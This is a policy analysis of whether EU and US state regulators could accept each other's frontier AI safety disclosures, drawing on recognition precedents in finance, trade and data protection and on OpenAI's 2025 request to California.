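# Recognizing foreign compliance: finance, data, tax and aviation precedents for EU and US frontier AI disclosure

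## What recognition means and which frontier AI duties it would cover

Recognition is one jurisdiction's decision to treat compliance with another's rules as meeting its own. Regulators use it to spare firms that work in both markets from satisfying two sets of rules with the same purpose. Derivatives dealers, securities issuers, aircraft makers and companies that move personal data all rely on some version of it. Whether to grant recognition is now also a question for frontier developers' duties, because the European Union and several US states require these companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to produce safety documents and report incidents.

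Suppose a California company earns more than $500 million a year and has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the usual measure of a training run's size. If it offers that model in Europe, it must explain to the European Commission how it assesses and limits the model's severe risks. California requires it to publish a framework on much the same subject and a report on the model, and to notify a state office of serious incidents. Most of the tests behind these documents are the same. For one filing to serve both, an authority on each side would have to decide that the other side's requirements are close enough to its own, and decide exactly what it was accepting.

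### Forms of recognition

A firm's home regulator is the authority where it is based, and a host regulator is the authority of a market it serves. For the San Francisco company, the Commission is a host regulator. Recognition normally comes from the host, which steps back to some degree and relies on the home regime.

Substituted compliance is the US term for one form of recognition, in which a foreign firm meets a US rule by obeying a comparable rule of its home country. A US agency must first make a comparability determination, a formal finding that the foreign rule is close enough. The US rule still applies, and the firm meets it through the home rule, so a firm that breaks the home rule also breaches the US one.

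The EU has two forms of recognition of its own. In an equivalence decision, the Commission finds that a non-EU country's rules and supervision match a given EU law, so good rules that nobody enforces would not pass. In an adequacy decision, which is part of data protection law, the Commission finds that a country protects personal data well enough for companies to transfer it there freely.

Under a mutual recognition agreement, which may be a treaty, each side accepts the other's rules, tests or certificates. A memorandum of understanding is a usually non-binding agreement between regulators to share information and help each other. It does not relieve firms of any duty, but regulators often want one in place before they grant recognition.

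| Form | Who decides | What the decision accepts | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substituted compliance | A US agency, alone | Compliance with a comparable foreign rule | The agency can amend or withdraw it |
| Equivalence decision | The Commission, alone | A country's rules and supervision, for one EU law | The Commission can withdraw it |
| Adequacy decision | The Commission, alone | A country's protection of personal data | The Commission can repeal it, and the EU's courts can annul it |
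| Mutual recognition agreement | Both sides together | The rules, tests or certificates that the agreement lists | It binds both sides until one leaves under its terms |

Three of the four forms of recognition are legally unilateral, even when they follow long negotiations. The EU could accept Californian filings this way without California accepting EU filings in return. A unilateral decision is also easier to withdraw than an agreement. An agreement gives firms more certainty, but it requires two willing parties with the power to sign.

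For AI, it matters most in practice whether the host accepts foreign rules, documents or test results. Accepting rules is the broadest option. The Commission would treat a developer that obeys California's statute as having met the matching European duty, and would in effect trust California to enforce it. Accepting documents is narrower. The European duty would stay in place, but the Commission would accept the safety framework that the developer wrote for California as fulfilling it. Accepting test results is narrower still. Each authority would keep its own duty and form, and would only agree not to ask for the same test twice. The obvious candidate would be an evaluation by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests frontier models by agreement with their developers.

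### What developers owe in Europe

The EU AI Act requires anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the European market to prepare technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the content used for training. Further duties apply to models with systemic risk, and a model is presumed to be in this tier once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state, European and voluntary frameworks up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists four duties for this tier: model evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting, and cybersecurity. Providers must also notify the Commission of such models, according to a Commission announcement reprinted in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until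 2 August 2027 to comply.

The Act words these duties broadly, and the Code of Practice gives the detail. The Code is a voluntary 2025 document that providers can use to show that they meet the Act. Providers that don't sign it must show this another way. The Code asks for two main safety documents. One is a company-wide Safety and Security Framework. The other is a model report on a single model's risks and safeguards, which the provider sends to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

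The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines one commitment in the Code, which shows how specific the framework has to be. A provider must say who in the company oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who gives assurance that the management works. The provider must then give those people money, staff, information and computing power. A framework that said only that "the board takes safety seriously" would not meet the commitment.

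Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through the AI Office, which can demand information and documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, and require corrective measures. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) on the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor. In serious cases the Commission can restrict a model's availability in the EU. The AI Office has a small staff, and fewer than a third of them worked on AI safety in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

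The office used its new powers within the month. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers before the office, dates the first requests to 24 August 2026. That date fits Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which reported on 26 August that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, had confirmed a first use of the powers that week. A legal commentary on Mondaq gives 29 August, which is too late to be consistent with the press reports.

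One set of requests dealt with safety and security, including independent external evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other dealt with copyright and training data, and Mondaq describes its recipients as more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training content nor joined informal talks with the office. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that the Commission's spokesman applied that figure to all the requests, so it is unclear how many developers had to answer on safety. The Commission has not named the recipients, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) places them in the United States, Europe and Asia.

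It is less clear how binding the letters are. Mondaq calls such requests legally binding. Mätzler reports that these were titled "Simple request for information", and under the Act's separate procedure for AI systems (products built on models), recipients may leave a simple request unanswered. A different provision governs models. The European Commission's *Article 91* summarizes it as allowing the AI Office to open a structured dialogue first and requiring each request to state its legal basis and purpose and specify the information sought. Mondaq interprets this article to mean that a model provider who ignores a request risks the full fine, so the mild title is probably not a safe reason to stay silent.

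The Commission sent its requests directly to developers, including American ones, and asked about matters that a published framework may not cover. In November it contacted OpenAI and Anthropic again. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarizes press reports that it wanted to know how many safety incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed. Accepting a Californian document in place of a European one would not by itself affect the Commission's power to ask such questions. Under a wider form of recognition, in which Brussels relied on American supervision, the terms would have to specify what happens to that power.

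### What developers owe in the United States

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first American statute of its kind. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. CSIS says it takes effect at the start of January 2027, but that is the date for New York's law. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the law covers frontier developers, defined as those that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million.

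Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model. The report lists the model's intended uses and restrictions, summarizes the developer's assessment of catastrophic risk, and describes the role of outside evaluators. Large developers must also publish a frontier AI framework and review it each year. The framework describes how the company identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, who governs that work, and how the company handles risks from models it uses only internally. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages.

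Companies must report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, the office also receives summaries of the companies' risk assessments. The state's attorney general enforces the act and can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to CSIS, its final version uses California's compute and revenue thresholds. Like California's law, it requires developers to publish a safety framework, but it gives them 72 hours to report most incidents. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, and New York's attorney general can sue them. Illinois approved a third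 law, SB 315, in 2026. It goes further than the other two by requiring developers to have an outside party evaluate their models, while California and New York only require them to disclose whether they did so.

Any model large enough for these state laws is also above the EU's threshold, which is ten times lower. Drawing on estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026 and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The first figure is probably too low, because the three models (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) are all from 2025 and developers seldom disclose the compute behind newer ones. Even so, recognition would help fewer companies than the EU threshold might suggest, because a developer whose largest model falls between the two thresholds has no Californian filing to offer.

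The two sides also differ in who reads the documents. According to Brookings, companies publish their frameworks under California's rules but submit them privately to the regulator in the EU. CSIS sees a smaller difference and counts publication, often in redacted or summarized form, as an element all the regimes share. On either account, the public does not see the fullest European document. A company that wanted to file a single text would have to write it for both the public and the AI Office, and might well write it more guardedly than it would for the AI Office alone.

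As of early December 2026, no federal statute required frontier developers to make such disclosures. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, wrote on 2 December that states were acting "in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation". The FRONTIER Act, the House bill that comes closest to requiring these disclosures, was still under revision according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), doubts that a divided government will soon settle the scope or timing of any law.

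Federal arrangements for frontier AI are mostly voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreements with CAISI for testing before release. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed an accord that promises internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord is not legally binding, sets no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise it. It therefore gives a foreign regulator no rules or supervision to recognize. The federal government does have binding powers over these models. CSIS records a June 2026 export control directive that blocked foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. However, those powers determine who may use a model and do not regulate the developer's public disclosures.

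### One regulator facing several

The AI Act is a regulation that applies directly in every EU member state. National authorities enforce most of its rules on AI systems, but only the Commission supervises model providers. A developer with a question about its model report therefore deals with one office, wherever in the EU it sells.

In the United States, a state may legislate on such matters until federal law validly overrides it, and each state's own officials enforce its law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The main federal efforts to override state laws since then have been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission policy statement, none of which is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy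 Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Meanwhile, more states may pass laws of their own. Michigan and Massachusetts have bills, and Utah legislator Doug Fiefia told Keith's panel that he will reintroduce his in the next session.

This makes recognition lopsided. The Commission could in principle assess California's law and reach one decision for the whole EU, but a developer whose EU compliance California accepted would still have duties in New York and Illinois. The Commission also could not make a finding about "the United States" as a whole, because the country has no single set of frontier AI rules. It would have to name a state or wait for Congress to legislate.

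### Where recognition stands

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the Commission and any US authority accept each other's frontier AI disclosures, or that either side accepts the other's unilaterally. This absence of evidence deserves only moderate weight, because outsiders would probably not hear of it if an AI Office official quietly let a developer reuse chapters of its Californian framework.

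The public material concerns other subjects. The EU's June 2026 regulations implementing its joint declaration with the United States are a "targeted tariff arrangement", according to Mondaq's *EU–US Tariff Agreement*, and cover industrial goods, fish, farm products and lobster. Brussels has also been seeking a global pact on AI, but had not persuaded Trump, according to press reports summarized by Uuk. Such a pact would aim at common rules, whereas recognition lets two regimes keep different ones. After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, welcomed the chance to discuss global AI governance with them but said it would take time, according to ANSA's *Von der Leyen, 'con Congresso Usa potremo parlare di governance dell'IA*.

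The closest any of these laws comes to recognition is a domestic US provision in SB 53. According to Brookings, California will accept compliance with comparable federal standards in place of a duplicate filing. Brookings gives the EU AI Act as an example of such a standard, which appears to be a mistake, since an EU regulation is not federal law.

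## The case for accepting the other side's compliance

Supporters of recognition argue that if a firm already obeys sound rules at home, and a regulator there enforces them, a second set of rules with the same purpose costs money and adds no protection. Two officials of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) developed this argument into a detailed proposal in 2007. OpenAI made a looser version of the argument to California in 2025.

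### The 2007 Blueprint

Foreign stock exchanges and broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for clients or for themselves) had to register with the SEC to serve US investors, even if their home regulator supervised them just as closely. Tafara and Peterson (2007), in *A Blueprint for Cross-Border Access to U.S. Investors*, proposed exempting some of them from registration. They objected that Americans who invested abroad were paying "transaction costs that provide investors with no real benefit". According to Ferraro (2007), in *Cross‐border access to US investors*, Tafara directed the SEC's Office of International Affairs and Peterson was its senior counsel, so the proposal came from inside the agency that would give up direct supervision.

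The exemption had demanding conditions. The foreign rules had to be comparable in substance to American ones, and the foreign regulator needed real oversight powers and an enforcement approach much like the SEC's. The two regulators also had to agree to share extensive information about supervision and enforcement. Even with the exemption in place, the SEC would keep its power to pursue fraud.

Tafara and Peterson presented all this mainly as a way to protect investors. Americans were already buying foreign securities, and national regulators who watched only their own markets left gaps in oversight. A formal arrangement would give the SEC more information about firms it could not easily supervise alone. This part of the argument fits frontier AI well, because California's emergency office and the EU's AI Office each receive incident reports that the other may never see, and a recognition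 agreement could require them to exchange these.

The Blueprint's aim fits AI less well. The proposal was meant to give investors access to products they could not otherwise buy in the United States, but the leading American models are already on sale in Europe. For AI, the benefit of recognition would have to come from lower costs or better supervision.

### What duplication costs

The economic argument depends largely on fixed costs. Chen and Mattoo (2004), in *Regionalism in Standards*, modelled an exporting manufacturer whose unit cost rises with the strictness of the importing country's standard. The firm also pays a fixed cost, F, once for each different standard it meets. A firm that earns V in each market after unit costs will enter a group of N markets that share a standard only if N × V is greater than F.

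Suppose a firm must spend 10 to meet a standard (F) and would earn 6 in each market before that cost (V). If two countries have separate standards, the firm would lose 4 in each, so it enters neither. If meeting one standard is enough for both, the firm spends 10, earns 12 and enters both. In this model, mutual recognition also lets firms choose whichever standard is cheaper to meet, which is welcome if the two standards protect people equally well but worrying if they don't.

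The cost of writing a safety framework is almost entirely fixed, since a developer with a hundred million users needs roughly the same document as one with a million. Under the model, recognition should therefore help small developers most. But California requires a framework only from large developers, which can afford to write a second one. The delay while specialists prepare and defend two filings may matter more to these developers than the expense.

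Regulators also duplicate work. Nicolaidis and Shaffer (2005), in *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes*, describe recognition as a search for a better division of labor between authorities, which spares the host regulator from repeating the home regulator's checks. The AI Office has an obvious interest in avoiding this repetition because its safety staff is small.

However, the savings from mutual recognition agreements are hard to demonstrate. *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* (Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans, 2016) reviewed the experience of OECD members and found no empirical evidence on whether the agreements save agencies resources. It also found that the European Commission, US regulators and Japan all considered them costly to run because they take up the time of highly specialized staff.

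### What the trade studies found

Chen and Mattoo tested their model on manufacturing trade among 42 countries between 1986 and 2001. The sample included 14 developing countries that accounted for over 80 percent of manufactured exports from outside the OECD. For each industry, they recorded which pairs of countries had harmonized their standards or signed a mutual recognition agreement and estimated how imports changed. They controlled for each industry's supply and demand in each year, and for lasting features of each pair of countries, such as distance.

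The results for recognition depended heavily on rules of origin, which determine whose products can benefit. Under the EU's agreements with the United States and Canada, a product tested in one partner is acceptable in the other even if it was made in a third country. The EU's agreements with Australia and New Zealand restrict this benefit to products made in the partner countries. The table converts the study's coefficients into changes in imports. Its last two columns come from a stricter test that also allows for changes over time in the general relationship between two countries.

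| Measure | Trade between partners | Imports from outsiders | Partners, stricter test | Outsiders, stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonization, per EU directive | +32% | +10% | +58% | +5% |
| Recognition open to outsiders' products | +89% | +118% | +38% | +29% |
| Recognition with restrictive rules of origin | about 10 times | −38% | about 11 times | −51% |

The tenfold increase is less impressive than it looks because, according to Chen and Mattoo, the affected industries may have traded very little beforehand. The estimated gain from open agreements also falls by more than half under the stricter test, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than their size. The gains probably do not arise because governments sign agreements for industries where trade is already growing, since the study found the opposite. Chen and Mattoo (2008) reported the same pattern in a later version.

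Restrictive agreements hurt poorer outsiders most. Imports from excluded developing countries fell by 39 percent, compared with 28 percent for excluded developed countries. When the EU and the United States began trade talks in 2013, Mattoo advised them to favor mutual recognition over harmonization and to attach no restrictive rules of origin. The drafters of a frontier AI agreement would likewise have to decide whether a Korean or Canadian developer that complies with California's law gets the same credit in Brussels as a Californian one.

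The wider literature is mostly positive, but limited. Correia de Brito and colleagues counted nine studies based on interviews, surveys or cases, of which six found a clear increase in trade and three found little or none. Two of three statistical studies also found an increase. The third looked at the EU's agreement with Australia only two or three years after it began, which may have been too soon to show an effect.

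They also explain why the gains are often modest. Most of these agreements leave both countries' rules as they are and only let a laboratory in the exporting country test products against the importing country's rules. One estimate they cite puts the average cost of regulatory and other non-tariff barriers for US goods entering the EU at 21.5 percent. Duplicate testing probably makes up only a few percentage points of that, and most of the rest comes from differences between the rules. The US–EU agreement of 1998 did not deliver even these modest gains. Only two of its six sectors were working by 2016, and they covered a fifth of the trade negotiators had expected.

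The nearest equivalent for frontier AI would be for the Commission to accept CAISI's test results. If the pattern for goods holds, this would save developers little, and accepting rules or documents would save them more. But Correia de Brito and colleagues found only two arrangements in which countries recognize each other's rules for goods in general, the EU's internal market and the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand. Both rest on unusually deep economic integration and shared political institutions. The trade studies therefore give good reason to expect some benefit from recognition in general, but almost no guidance on how much developers would save if regulators recognized each other's disclosure rules.

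### Managed recognition

Nicolaidis and Shaffer argue that recognition in practice is always "managed", so a regulator can accept foreign rules without blindly trusting a foreign government. The host country hands some of its authority to the home country on agreed conditions, after both have worked out which differences between their systems they can tolerate. That assessment is often highly political. Governments can also agree on minimum common standards first, start with a few sectors and add more later, keep a right to suspend the arrangement, and have their regulators check on each other.

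The host can keep its objective while giving up a particular way of pursuing it. In *Cassis de Dijon* (1979), the European Court of Justice held that Germany could not use its own product standards to keep out a French aperitif, because a label would protect consumers with less harm to trade. The Commission could similarly accept a Californian safety framework and ask for a short supplement on whatever California's law leaves out.

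The EU could also limit what it accepts. For example, it might accept the company-wide framework required by California but still require its own report on each model. It could also require the state to pass on incident reports, and withdraw its decision if California stopped enforcing the law or Congress overrode it. These limits would address much of the worry about blind trust, but monitoring every condition would take up some of the staff time in Brussels that recognition is supposed to free.

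Nicolaidis and Shaffer add that countries recognize foreign rules all the time without deciding to. When Americans buy Mexican goods, they accept that Mexican labor law governed how workers made them. Traditionally, the importing country regulated the product and the exporting country regulated how firms produced it. The AI Act goes further by also regulating how a California company manages risk internally. On this view, if the EU relied on California for some of that regulation, it would partly restore the traditional split between importing and exporting countries.

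### OpenAI's request to California

On 11 August 2025, while California was considering its frontier AI law, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Governor Newsom. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked the state to treat developers as compliant if they had signed "a parallel regulatory framework like the CoP" (the EU's Code of Practice) or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency such as CAISI.

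He argued that the Code already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering, and that national bodies could carry out reviews "that a state simply cannot do" because such reviews require sensitive information and national security expertise. In a post the next day, OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety. Both texts also said that inconsistent state rules would help Chinese competitors.

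A state emergency office is poorly placed to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. That is a serious reason to rely on CAISI for tests, but a weaker reason to waive a duty to publish, because a developer can let CAISI test its models in private and still tell the public nothing about how it manages risk.

The request also set far weaker conditions than the Blueprint. Tafara and Peterson wanted the SEC to compare the rules, examine the foreign regulator and secure a flow of information before it exempted anyone. Lehane proposed that signing the Code should be enough. The letter included no way to check that signatories were following the Code, and no power for California to act if they weren't. OpenAI also stood to benefit, because it already had an agreement with CAISI and had announced a week earlier that it would sign the Code.

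California did not adopt the proposal. SB 53, which Newsom signed seven weeks later, defers only to comparable federal standards, so signing the EU Code does not exempt a company from any of SB 53's requirements. Equally important, California's provision depends on what the other standard requires, while OpenAI's proposal would have depended on whether the company had signed up.

### Certifying jurisdictions

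*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes a more ambitious arrangement, in which states create an International AI Organization to certify jurisdictions, rather than individual firms or AI projects, against minimum standards of oversight. Each government would still regulate its own developers. Certified states could refuse imports whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified jurisdictions and stop exporting specialized chips to those jurisdictions.

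Certification by a central body would require far fewer assessments than having each jurisdiction judge the others. Ten jurisdictions would need 90 separate decisions to assess one another, but a central body could certify them all with ten decisions. A common certificate would also make it harder for a government to approve a friendly country's weak rules as a political favor.

The proposal depends on an organization that does not exist and on standards that countries have not agreed on. It also fits the United States poorly, because the country has no national disclosure rules for a body that certifies countries to assess. The trade restrictions are deliberately harsh on outsiders. Chen and Mattoo's results for restrictive agreements suggest that developing countries could bear much of the harm unless they had a realistic way to get certified.

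### One document for two regimes

OpenAI has since tried to satisfy both sides without waiting for either to recognize the other. In May 2026 it released a Frontier Governance Framework that, according to the trade publication CIO Dive, responds to California's act and cites the EU's Code of Practice. It covers how the company assesses and reduces risks such as cyberattacks, manages risk internally and responds to incidents.

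This is evidence that the two regimes overlap. At least one large developer thought their demands close enough to address in a single text, which makes Lehane's claim that the requirements are similar look more credible. But a single text does not show that the requirements are equivalent, because a company can write one document for two sets of rules by including everything that either requires. Publication also does not show that the AI Office or California's attorney general considers the text sufficient.

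The framework also somewhat weakens the economic case for recognition. If a developer can already meet both duties with one document, recognition would save it little drafting. The savings would have to come from elsewhere, such as answering one regulator's questions instead of two, or not having to revise the text whenever either side changes its rules.

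## The case for separate oversight and the case for shared formats

Some opponents of recognition think each public needs its own supervisor and that a foreign authority cannot replace it. Others would let regulators rely on each other's work but consider formal recognition unnecessary. They think most of the savings would come from documents, tests and incident forms that any regulator can use.

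### Why each public might want its own supervisor

One worry is that once a host jurisdiction accepts several sets of rules, companies have a reason to put themselves under the laxest, and competitors that can't do so have a reason to complain. Verdier's *Mutual Recognition in International Finance* (2011) recounts that when the SEC considered admitting foreign stock exchanges, some American exchanges wanted it to relax the most burdensome US rules first. Regulators who give in to such demands can start a race to the bottom. A European AI developer that had to send the AI Office a full model report, while a Californian rival filed only its state documents, would have the same complaint.

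Mahoney (1991) argued that competition among markets and their rules would protect investors adequately, and suggested that regulators may dislike competition for the same reasons businesses do. But investors choose where to put their money. People hurt by a cyberattack that an AI model helped carry out chose neither the model nor its regulator, so competition does much less to protect them.

Accountability is a separate concern. Gadinis (2011), in *A Response to Pierre-Hugues Verdier by Stavros Gadinis*, asked whether a government would spend money to rescue a failing bank's foreign branches if their collapse would barely affect its voters. California's attorney general is in a similar position, since he would lose few votes over a model failure that harmed people in Poland.

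The same concern applies to California relying on EU rules. California's Assembly passed SB 53 by 57 votes to 7 and its Senate by 29 to 8, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. If the legislature had accepted the EU's Code of Practice instead, a later revision of the Code could have changed what Californians learn about frontier AI companies without a vote by their legislators.

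Supporters of separate oversight also argue that a second reviewer catches what the first one missed. Suppose a reviewer overlooks a flaw in a safety assessment 30 percent of the time. Two reviewers working independently would both overlook it only 9 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3). But if both read the same text by the same developer, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the figure could stay close to 30 percent. The argument therefore supports having each authority ask its own questions and run its own tests, but it does little to justify making a company write two documents.

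### When recognition is stable

Verdier, a law professor, describes recognition as a prisoner's dilemma. Both governments gain if each supervises its own firms well and opens its market to the other's firms. But each would gain more if its firms had access abroad while it saved money on supervising them.

This kind of cheating is hard to detect. A foreign government can read a statute, but it can't easily tell whether the officials who enforce it are competent, independent or concerned about harm to foreigners. The SEC's careless handling of fraud allegations against the financier Bernard Madoff, for example, became known only after investors had lost their money.

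The EU deals with the problem internally through common institutions, which can monitor member states and take them to court. Two separate jurisdictions usually have only the threat of withdrawal. Verdier concludes that recognition between them is likely to work only under narrow conditions:

- Both sides have well-developed markets, similar regulatory aims and supervisors of comparable strength.
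- Enough firms want access to the other market to push for an agreement.
- The regulators cooperate on supervision and enforcement much more closely than existing international agreements require.
- Neither side is relying on recognition to improve the other's standards.

The threat of withdrawal also has to matter. It won't deter a government that cares more about a quick gain than about long-term access.

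Verdier's main example is the SEC's August 2008 arrangement with Australia, which put much of Tafara and Peterson's Blueprint into practice. The partners were well matched, and by some measures Australia enforced its securities laws at least as aggressively as the United States. They agreed to review whether their rules were still comparable at least every five years, and either could leave on sixty days' notice. By the time Verdier's article appeared, the SEC had not granted any exemptions under the arrangement.

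The financial crisis and a change of administration had drawn attention away from the plan, and several of its supporters had left the SEC. Demand was also weak, because large American brokers could already operate in many foreign markets. Gadinis found it puzzling that two countries with a common language and legal tradition had made so little progress. He wrote that this may have reflected a mere change of priorities or a need for stronger institutions. A single arrangement that stalled during a financial crisis isn't enough evidence to decide between these explanations.

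Australia's agreement with New Zealand did better. It covered disclosure documents for securities offerings, and issuers had used it 217 times by October 2009, about sixteen months after it took effect. Australian issuers accounted for all but six of those uses, so the benefits were lopsided. Still, the agreement supports Verdier's point that a host can check whether a prospectus follows the rules more easily than it can judge how well a foreign authority supervises a firm. That favors accepting a Californian safety framework over relying on California to supervise the developer that wrote it.

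The EU and California are a doubtful match under Verdier's conditions. Their aims are similar, but neither has much of a record of enforcing these laws. Demand for recognition may also be weak, because the leading developers already sell in Europe. A government that believes a few months' lead in AI is decisive might also supervise laxly and accept the later penalty.

The SEC's talks with Canada stalled, apparently because Canada left securities regulation to its provinces. The EU would face much the same difficulty with US states.

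Pan (2011), in *A Response to Pierre-Hugues Verdier by Eric Pan*, agreed that recognition agreements are fragile but blamed changing markets more than cheating. In 2004 the SEC set up a program to supervise large investment banks as groups, because the EU required supervision equivalent to its own. The program failed to supervise several of them adequately, and the SEC ended it during the 2008 crisis. Pan added that regulators had no reliable way to measure comparability, which made these agreements "acts of faith". If he is right, recognition would be especially hard for frontier AI, because new models could make a careful comparison of two sets of rules out of date within a year or two.

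### Signing a code and complying with it

Critics made a narrower objection to OpenAI's 2025 letter asking California to treat signatories of the EU Code as compliant. *The Safe Harbor Trap* (nomadsvagabonds, 2025) argues that the letter confused harmonization with substitution, using the language of the first to ask for the second. Harmonization aligns definitions and cuts duplicate paperwork but leaves each authority its power to enforce, whereas substitution automatically counts compliance with one framework as compliance with another.

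The critic added that the Code is not itself the law, so California would have kept fewer means of enforcement than the EU. Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, described SB 53 as turning developers' earlier voluntary commitments into law. OpenAI's proposal would have partly reversed that.

The critics are right that a signature does not prove compliance, but they understate how strong the European system is. The AI Act binds developers whether or not they sign, and the Commission can now fine those that break it. That power was still a year away when OpenAI wrote its letter. Even now, California could not impose those fines itself and would depend on the Commission to act.

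Substituted compliance can be stricter than OpenAI's version. Under the Australian arrangement, the SEC kept its power to pursue fraud, as the Blueprint had proposed. Exempt firms had to tell US investors that most American rules did not apply to them, and the SEC could ask its Australian counterpart for examination reports and details of a firm's internal controls.

California could likewise require a developer to hand over the documents it had sent to the AI Office and publish a version of them. The state could ask the office whether it had found any breach, and let the attorney general sue over false statements. These checks would answer the objection that a signature proves nothing. But they would need the AI Office to share what it knows, and the Commission has not yet even named the companies it questioned in August.

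### Common formats without recognition

Christoph (2026), in *The EU’s Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least*, proposes standardizing how developers report their safety evaluations, while each regulator decides for itself whether the results are good enough. Each model report would include a summary in a fixed format, listing the model version tested, the hazards assessed and the statistical tests used. The summary would also describe how evaluators tried to draw out dangerous capabilities, and whether they could examine the model's inner workings or only its answers.

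A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could read this summary and decide whether the evaluation met its own threshold, without ordering a new evaluation. If the AI Office accepted free-form reports instead, each jurisdiction might design its own template, and a developer could have to prepare five different packages for the same model.

Christoph sees evaluations, documents and incident reports as parts of one system. Evaluations produce claims about risk, and documents let regulators in other countries examine those claims. Incident reports show which claims were wrong, so they are most useful when regulators can combine them across countries. The Commission already sought to align its draft guidance on incidents with the OECD's reporting framework.

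This approach avoids much of what worries supporters of separate oversight. Regulators keep their powers, and they don't have to vouch for foreign regulators or decide whether two laws are equivalent. Christoph would standardize only the reporting, so evaluators could still use different methods, which can reveal different risks.

A common format doesn't ensure that the contents are true, though. Christoph acknowledges that there are few qualified evaluators and no agreed standards to make their results comparable. He wanted the AI Office to publish a template before enforcement began in August 2026 and to endorse minimum working conditions for outside evaluators. The office's first requests to developers that month included questions about independent external evaluation, which suggests the documents it already had didn't contain enough information.

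### The Brussels effect

Christoph expects the European format to spread without an agreement between governments. If meeting the EU's expectations costs a company less than preparing separate documents for every country, the company will use the European version everywhere. This is close to what the legal scholar Anu Bradford called the "Brussels effect" in 2012. She argued that the EU can set rules for companies around the world because they want to sell to its large market.

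Bradford's account requires the EU to have a market too valuable for companies to leave, the expertise to regulate it, and the will to set strict rules. The rules must apply to something that companies can't easily move elsewhere, such as sales to European consumers. Following one standard worldwide must also be cheaper for companies than keeping separate versions. Foreign governments may later copy the European rule, often because companies that already follow it want their domestic competitors to do the same.

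The last of these conditions fits AI models better than documents about them. Training a separate model for Europe would be extremely expensive, so European demands about how developers test a model could affect the version that Americans use. Writing a separate report for the AI Office is much cheaper. A developer could therefore run the tests that European regulators demand and still give Californians only the information that California law requires.

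Christoph's argument relies more on low cost than on strict rules. He expects it to apply best to countries that import AI, because countries that want to build it may prefer their own methods of assurance even if those cost more. The United States is plainly in the second group. American states have also influenced each other without Brussels, as when New York adopted California's thresholds. The effect could plausibly make developers' testing and reporting somewhat more alike, but it is a weak reason to expect American authorities to adopt a European form.

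### Private regulators with several licenses

Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose in *Regulatory Markets* that governments license private companies to regulate AI developers. Each government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as high confidence that a model can't help terrorists make biological weapons. Developers would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator, which would choose its own methods and could impose requirements or collect fines. The government would audit these regulators and could suspend or revoke the license of any that failed to achieve the outcomes. Clark works at Anthropic, an AI developer that would have to buy this oversight.

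A private regulator could hold licenses from several governments at once. In Hadfield and Clark's example, seven regulators check whether facial recognition systems treat demographic groups fairly. Three of them audit the training data, three run statistical tests on the results, and one uses panels that work much like juries. Country A licenses all seven. Country B distrusts the panels and licenses only the other six, and Country C rejects the regulators that look only at training data.

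A company that hires a statistical regulator can sell in all three countries, even if each sets a different target for fairness. Governments could also recognize tests that a private regulator carried out in another jurisdiction. Each government would judge the regulator's methods and results, which is a smaller task than judging another country's whole legal system.

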